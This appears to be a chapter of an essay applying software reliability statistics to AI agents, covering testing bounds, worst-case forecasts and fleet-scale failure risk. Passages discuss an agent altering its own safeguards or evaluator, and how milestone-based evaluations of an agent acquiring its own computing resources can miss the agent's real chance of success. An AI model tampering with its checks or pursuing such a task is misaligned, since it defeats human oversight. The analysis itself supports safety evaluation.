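Bishop and Bloomfield also consider what happens when their assumptions fail. If engineers need several failures to diagnose each fault, the bound rises in proportion to that number. A faulty repair may introduce a new fault, but in the long run nearly the same limit applies to the new fault as to the one it replaced. If each repair has a 10% chance of introducing another fault, for example, ten original faults become about 11 in total. A new kind of use is like a new program, since the faults that only it can trigger have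 had no time to appear. In data from telephone exchanges, reliability sometimes fell after long use, apparently because newly installed exchanges triggered new faults.

Nobody knows how to count a language model's faults, which is a more basic problem. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of software with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and repair don't change the failure rate. An agent may be close to this case if each of its mistakes depends on an unusual combination of request, document and wording. Retraining to remove one mistake can also change the model's behavior elsewhere, which violates the assumption that repairs don't affect other faults.

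### Premises that fail once and premises that fail at each step

The guarantees of all four designs hold only while certain premises are true. How serious this weakness is depends on whether a premise is settled once or has a new chance to fail at every step.

Suppose a design keeps F(n) below 1% as long as its premise holds. If there is a 2% chance that the premise was false from the start, F(n) is at most 3% for a run of any length. If the premise instead has an independent one in 100,000 chance of failing at each task, and every such lapse causes a failure, F(n) can reach 2% after 1,000 tasks and 64% after 100,000, and it approaches one as the run continues. The recurring risk becomes the larger of the two after about 2,000 tasks.

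| Design | A premise that may be wrong once | A premise that may fail repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | The evaluation measures the right thing | The scorer gives sound verdicts on each new change |
| Deterministic check | The rule covers every route to the forbidden result | A model picks out the relevant rules for each task |
| Asking for help | The person understands the company's policy | The agent notices each time it ought to ask |
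| Fault removal | Engineers can see this type of failure when it occurs | Each update leaves the software without new faults |

One design can depend on both sorts of premise. In the guard by Shen and colleagues, a language model translates each rule into a condition once, and a mistake in that translation stays until someone corrects it. But a language model also selects the rules that apply to each new task. If it missed a relevant rule in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the agent broke that rule in 10% of those cases, the hazard would be 0.0001 per task. F(n) would therefore approach one as n grows, even though the final check is deterministic.

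Engineers can sometimes replace a recurring premise with one that is settled once. For instance, they could build the backup rule into the delete command so that no model has to decide whether it applies. A person could then inspect the rule before the agent starts work. But the agent would also back up files that the user wants permanently deleted.

The total probability of failure can keep growing if an agent can alter its own safeguards. Wu and colleagues prevent the changes governed by the budget from altering the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. If each change instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the evaluator, a system that changed itself a billion times would be practically certain to lose its protection.

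## What testing can establish, and for how long a run

The most obvious evidence that any of these designs works is a long test without failures. Such a test can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show on its own that F(n) is bounded.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. To find which rates the record makes implausible, set this chance to 5%:

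(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this limit is close to −ln 0.05 / n, or about 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 clean tasks, the limit is 0.3%. Short tests give much looser limits. By the exact formula, eight successes in eight attempts at a task only put the failure rate on that task below about 31%, and 20 out of 20 only put it below 14%.

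For 99% confidence the constant is 4.6 instead of 3. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a system that survives 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a failure rate below 0.001 with 99% confidence. (The formula above gives 4,603. Their figure matches a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely.)

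A low limit on the failure rate may still allow a high F(n). If the true rate equals the 95% limit, the agent by definition has a 95% chance of failing at least once in another n tasks. To be 95% confident that F(N) is at most 5% over a run of N tasks, a tester needs a test with no failures that is about 58 times as long as the run. For an F(N) of at most 1%, the test has to be about 300 times as long.

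### What a clean record takes for granted

The calculation by Bishop and colleagues assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that the test tasks represent real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents. If a checker catches a random 70% of failures, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 4.3/n. If it always misses some kind of failure, no number of tests can limit how often that kind occurs. Unrepresentative tasks also hide failures. If the test leaves out a type of request that makes up 2% of real use, and the agent fails 5% of those requests, its real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, but the test will never reveal those failures.

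The record also applies only to the tested system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or its document collection changes. They want developers to retest the affected parts after every change of prompt or workflow. A company that updates its agent every month may therefore never have more than a month's relevant evidence.

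Bishop and colleagues also show that if an expert can say only that the failure rate is below y with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. In this worst case, the rate is y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. Even 99% confidence in a rate below 0.001 allows a failure probability of 1.1%, eleven times the claimed bound. A rate of 1 would be absurd for a system that has just passed thousands of tests, unless the doubt is about whether those tests were representative.

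### Why no test can establish a rate of zero

A finite test cannot confirm that an agent is fault-free, though a single failure proves that it is not. Suppose agent X cannot fail, while agent Y fails one task in a billion and so is certain to fail eventually in an endless run. In a test of a million tasks, X always has a clean record, and Y has one 99.9% of the time. If a method based only on this record declares X fault-free 95% of the time, it must also declare Y fault-free at least 94.9% of the time. A longer test would distinguish X from Y, but not X from an agent that fails one task in a trillion.

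Testing can establish even less if the hazard can change over time. Whether F(n) is bounded depends on whether the hazards have a finite sum, and the first million terms of a series do not affect whether its sum is finite. Even a tester who knew the first million hazards exactly, and knew that all of them were below one, could not tell whether F(n) was bounded.

A tester can draw a conclusion about an endless run only by adding an assumption, which then largely determines the conclusion. Suppose the failure rate is constant and the tester initially treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the probability of N more clean tasks is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), which is about one half for N = n and goes to zero as N grows. On this assumption, eventual failure is certain however long the clean record is. If the tester instead starts with a 10% probability that the failure rate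 is exactly zero, a clean record can never reduce that probability, so the probability that an endless run has no failures stays at 10% or above.

### Very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculated how long it would take to measure the failure rates that engineers want for flight computers. A failure probability of 10^(−9) for a ten-hour flight means one failure in about 10^10 hours. With a single copy under test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

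An AI company is better placed because it can run thousands of copies of an agent for the price of the computing time. Tests can also run faster than real use. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days to meet the same standard. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that someone has to determine whether each answer is right. For an agent that writes software or handles legal documents, checking the answers is probably harder than running the tests.

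Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed one bug and 0.08% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-computer standard. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the last bugs almost never cause a failure.

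Self-driving cars face the same difficulty, though the standard is less demanding. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than the average American driver. This is the rule of three applied to about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If the assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million miles would be enough.

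### Testing the parts of a task

A tester can sometimes learn more from a few tests by dividing a rare event into stages. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources, evaluators divide the task into milestones and run the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what can be concluded if the agent never passes any milestone. The event to prevent here is the agent completing the whole task during a campaign of B attempts at individual milestones.

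The answer depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Let it pass milestone i with probability p_i, and let there be k milestones. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs k passes in a row. Such a streak can begin at only B − k + 1 places, so

P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k.

If the agent keeps its progress, the k passes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and the first factor becomes C(B, k), the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B.

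The paper applies its formula to a published record in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the completion probability is at most 1%. If failures send the agent back to the start, the formula covers campaigns of up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record is enough for only ten attempts.

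For long campaigns, the main theorem gives the smallest number of failed test attempts that can support such a claim. With a target probability ε and confidence 1 − γ, it is approximately

ln(1/γ) × (B^a / (a! × ε))^(1/K).

Here checkpoints divide the task into segments, a is the number of segments that the agent is still unlikely to complete within the campaign, and K is the number of milestones in those segments. With four milestones, the number of failed test attempts needed as evidence grows with the fourth root of B if there are no checkpoints, and in proportion to B if there is a checkpoint after every milestone. For a million attempts and a target of 0.01%, that is about 1,200 failed test attempts without checkpoints and 16 million with them.

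The saving is large. Forty failed runs of the whole task would only put the agent's success rate per run below 8.8%, while forty failures spread over four milestones put it below 0.006%. But the difference comes entirely from the assumptions:

- The agent has to pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts or other routes, and a failure really does erase the progress it is supposed to erase.
- Every attempt counts toward the total of B.
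- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was in the test.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check the last of these. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that gets it past every milestone, and in the rest it gets past none. An evaluator who starts each test afresh sees a pass rate of 8.8% at each milestone. The formula then gives an uninterrupted run a 0.006% chance of success, when the real chance is 8.8%. Even if all the assumptions hold, a finite test record covers only a finite campaign, because an agent with any fixed positive chance at every milestone will eventually complete the task if it can keep trying.

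### A worst-case forecast

The other way to draw a stronger conclusion from a clean record is to combine it with evidence about how engineers built the system. Strigini and Povyakalo start from a probability P that the system is fault-free, as in the earlier survival formula, and assume nothing about how often a faulty system would fail.

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a failure and now faces n more. If it is faulty with failure rate q, it gets through n tasks with probability x = (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' theorem, its chance of getting through the next n is

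(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x).

This forecast is close to one if x is close to zero, because a faulty agent would almost certainly have failed already, or if x is close to one, because a faulty agent then hardly ever fails. The forecast is lowest in between, at x = √P/(1 + √P), where it equals 2√P/(1 + √P). Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the probability over many possible failure rates can't make it lower.

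Their example is a fleet of cars that has used a system for a year without a failure and will use it equally for another year. If P was 0.5 beforehand, they put the chance of a second clean year above 80%, and if P was 0.9, above 95%. The formula gives 82.8% and 97.4%. Longer forecasts come from the same calculation:

| Length of next run, relative to the clean record | Worst case for P = 0.5 | Worst case for P = 0.9 |
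|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equal | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 times | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| No end | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the clean record has no effect on the guarantee. A faulty agent may fail so rarely that the test had almost no chance of exposing it, so the only guarantee for an endless run is the P that the assessor started with.

An assumption that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic forecast than the worst case. Suppose again that P = 0.5, and that all failure rates are equally likely if the agent is faulty. This seems pessimistic because a faulty agent would fail half its tasks on average, but Strigini and Povyakalo call such conservatism deceptive. Almost all faulty agents would fail at least once in a test of 1,000 tasks, so a clean test makes a fault very unlikely. The forecast probability of completing the next 1,000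 tasks without failure is then 99.95%, compared with 82.8% in the worst case.

The strength of this guarantee depends on P, which people estimate by judging the design and the checks on it. Such judgements can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. A P of 90% may be reasonable for a simple permission check but not, as explained earlier, for a language model's answers. A P of 1% guarantees only an 18% chance that a second run of the same length will also be clean.

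The 2022 paper on bootstrapping assumes that nobody will have much confidence in an accident rate of exactly zero for self-driving cars on public roads, so it uses confidence in a very low rate instead, such as 80% confidence in at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres of test driving, a rate that low is almost as good as zero. The same substitution would work for an agent if the run is short compared with the expected time to a failure at the assumed rate.

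### Extending confidence one period at a time

Aircraft makers can't test a new type for as many flights as it will make in service. Rushby and colleagues estimate that a type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights over its service life, while the manufacturer may make only about 1,000 before certification. They argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

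The 2022 paper calculates that, with P = 0.92, a clean record supports 95% confidence in a further run about five times as long. For a fleet of constant size, one clean year therefore supports that confidence for another five years. If vehicles join the fleet at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time and reaches six times its first-year level after √6, or about 2.45, years. One clean year then supports the same confidence for only 1.45 more years. In another example, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 before recovering.

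A fleet of AI agents could grow much faster than a fleet of cars. If its size doubles every month, total use also doubles every month and reaches six times its current level in about 2.6 months. While that growth continues, this interval stays the same, however long the company goes without a failure.

Accepting a 5% risk in every period can still keep the total risk bounded. With P = 0.92, the probability of ever failing is at most 8% when judged from the start, because the same possible fault accounts for the risk in every period. The total risk would keep growing if each period had its own independent 5% risk, as with an error budget that starts afresh every year. The 8% limit also no longer holds if the agent changes between periods, because each new version may have a new fault. Later forecasts depend on early customers bearing the risk, which is hard to defend if one failure could kill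 someone.

### Deployments that end

Since every deployment ends, one could argue that the limit of F(n) is irrelevant. For a deployment of N tasks and a tolerance α, meaning the highest acceptable chance of any failure, it is enough that

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ α,

which for small α requires a failure rate of about α/N. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calculate, for example, that a system needs a failure rate of about one in a million to have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 demands.

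This argument is correct when N is known, because F(N) is then the relevant measure (see the first section). It is weaker in practice because N is often much larger than it looks. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, each doing ten tasks a day, and each task fails independently with probability one in a million. The company then runs 300,000 tasks a day and should expect a failure about every three days on average.

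| Period | F for one agent | F for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.001% | 26% |
| 1 week | 0.007% | 88% |
| 30 days | 0.03% | 99.99% |
| 1 year | 0.36% | about 100% |

A customer with one agent would be right to ignore the risk, but the company should expect its first failure within days and about 110 failures in a year. To keep the chance of any failure in a year at 5%, the company would need a failure rate of about one in two billion tasks. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 6.4 billion tasks without a failure, or 58 years of work for the whole fleet.

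These numbers are based on the assumption that the agents fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If failures come in clusters, the first failure will probably come later than the table shows, but it may involve thousands of agents at once.

Aviation regulators set safety targets for the whole fleet of an aircraft type. Under the American rules quoted by Strigini and Povyakalo, designers must not expect catastrophic failures "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". N is finite, because every type eventually retires, but it covers every flight by every aircraft. Regulators usually express the target as a probability of about 10^(−9) or less per flight hour. Zhao and colleagues report that the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little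 under two hours. A system that failed at exactly 10^(−9) per hour would have had up to a 15% chance of at least one failure over those flights. For a large enough fleet, even that rate may not achieve the rule's purpose.

Western civil aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence of good software development practice rather than a statistical demonstration that the software meets this rate, according to Bishop and colleagues. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, but the individual systems it assesses usually have less extreme targets.

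### When a finite target is enough

A finite target is enough if someone can cap N across all copies of the agent and the evidence supports a failure rate of about α/N. Suppose a company wants an agent to move 1,000 customer accounts to a new database and will accept a 5% chance of any failure. It needs about 58,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible if each takes a minute and a program can check the result. The company can switch the agent off after the move, so it doesn't matter whether F(n) would have approached one.

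A ceiling on the number of tasks is harder to set for an agent that answers customers every day. When the company retires that agent, it will probably replace it with another that does the same work, so ending one deployment does little to limit the total. The company can accept that some answers will be poor and track the failure rate, as long as customers can query them. But if a failure would delete every customer's data, the required rate soon becomes too low to test, and the company would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete.
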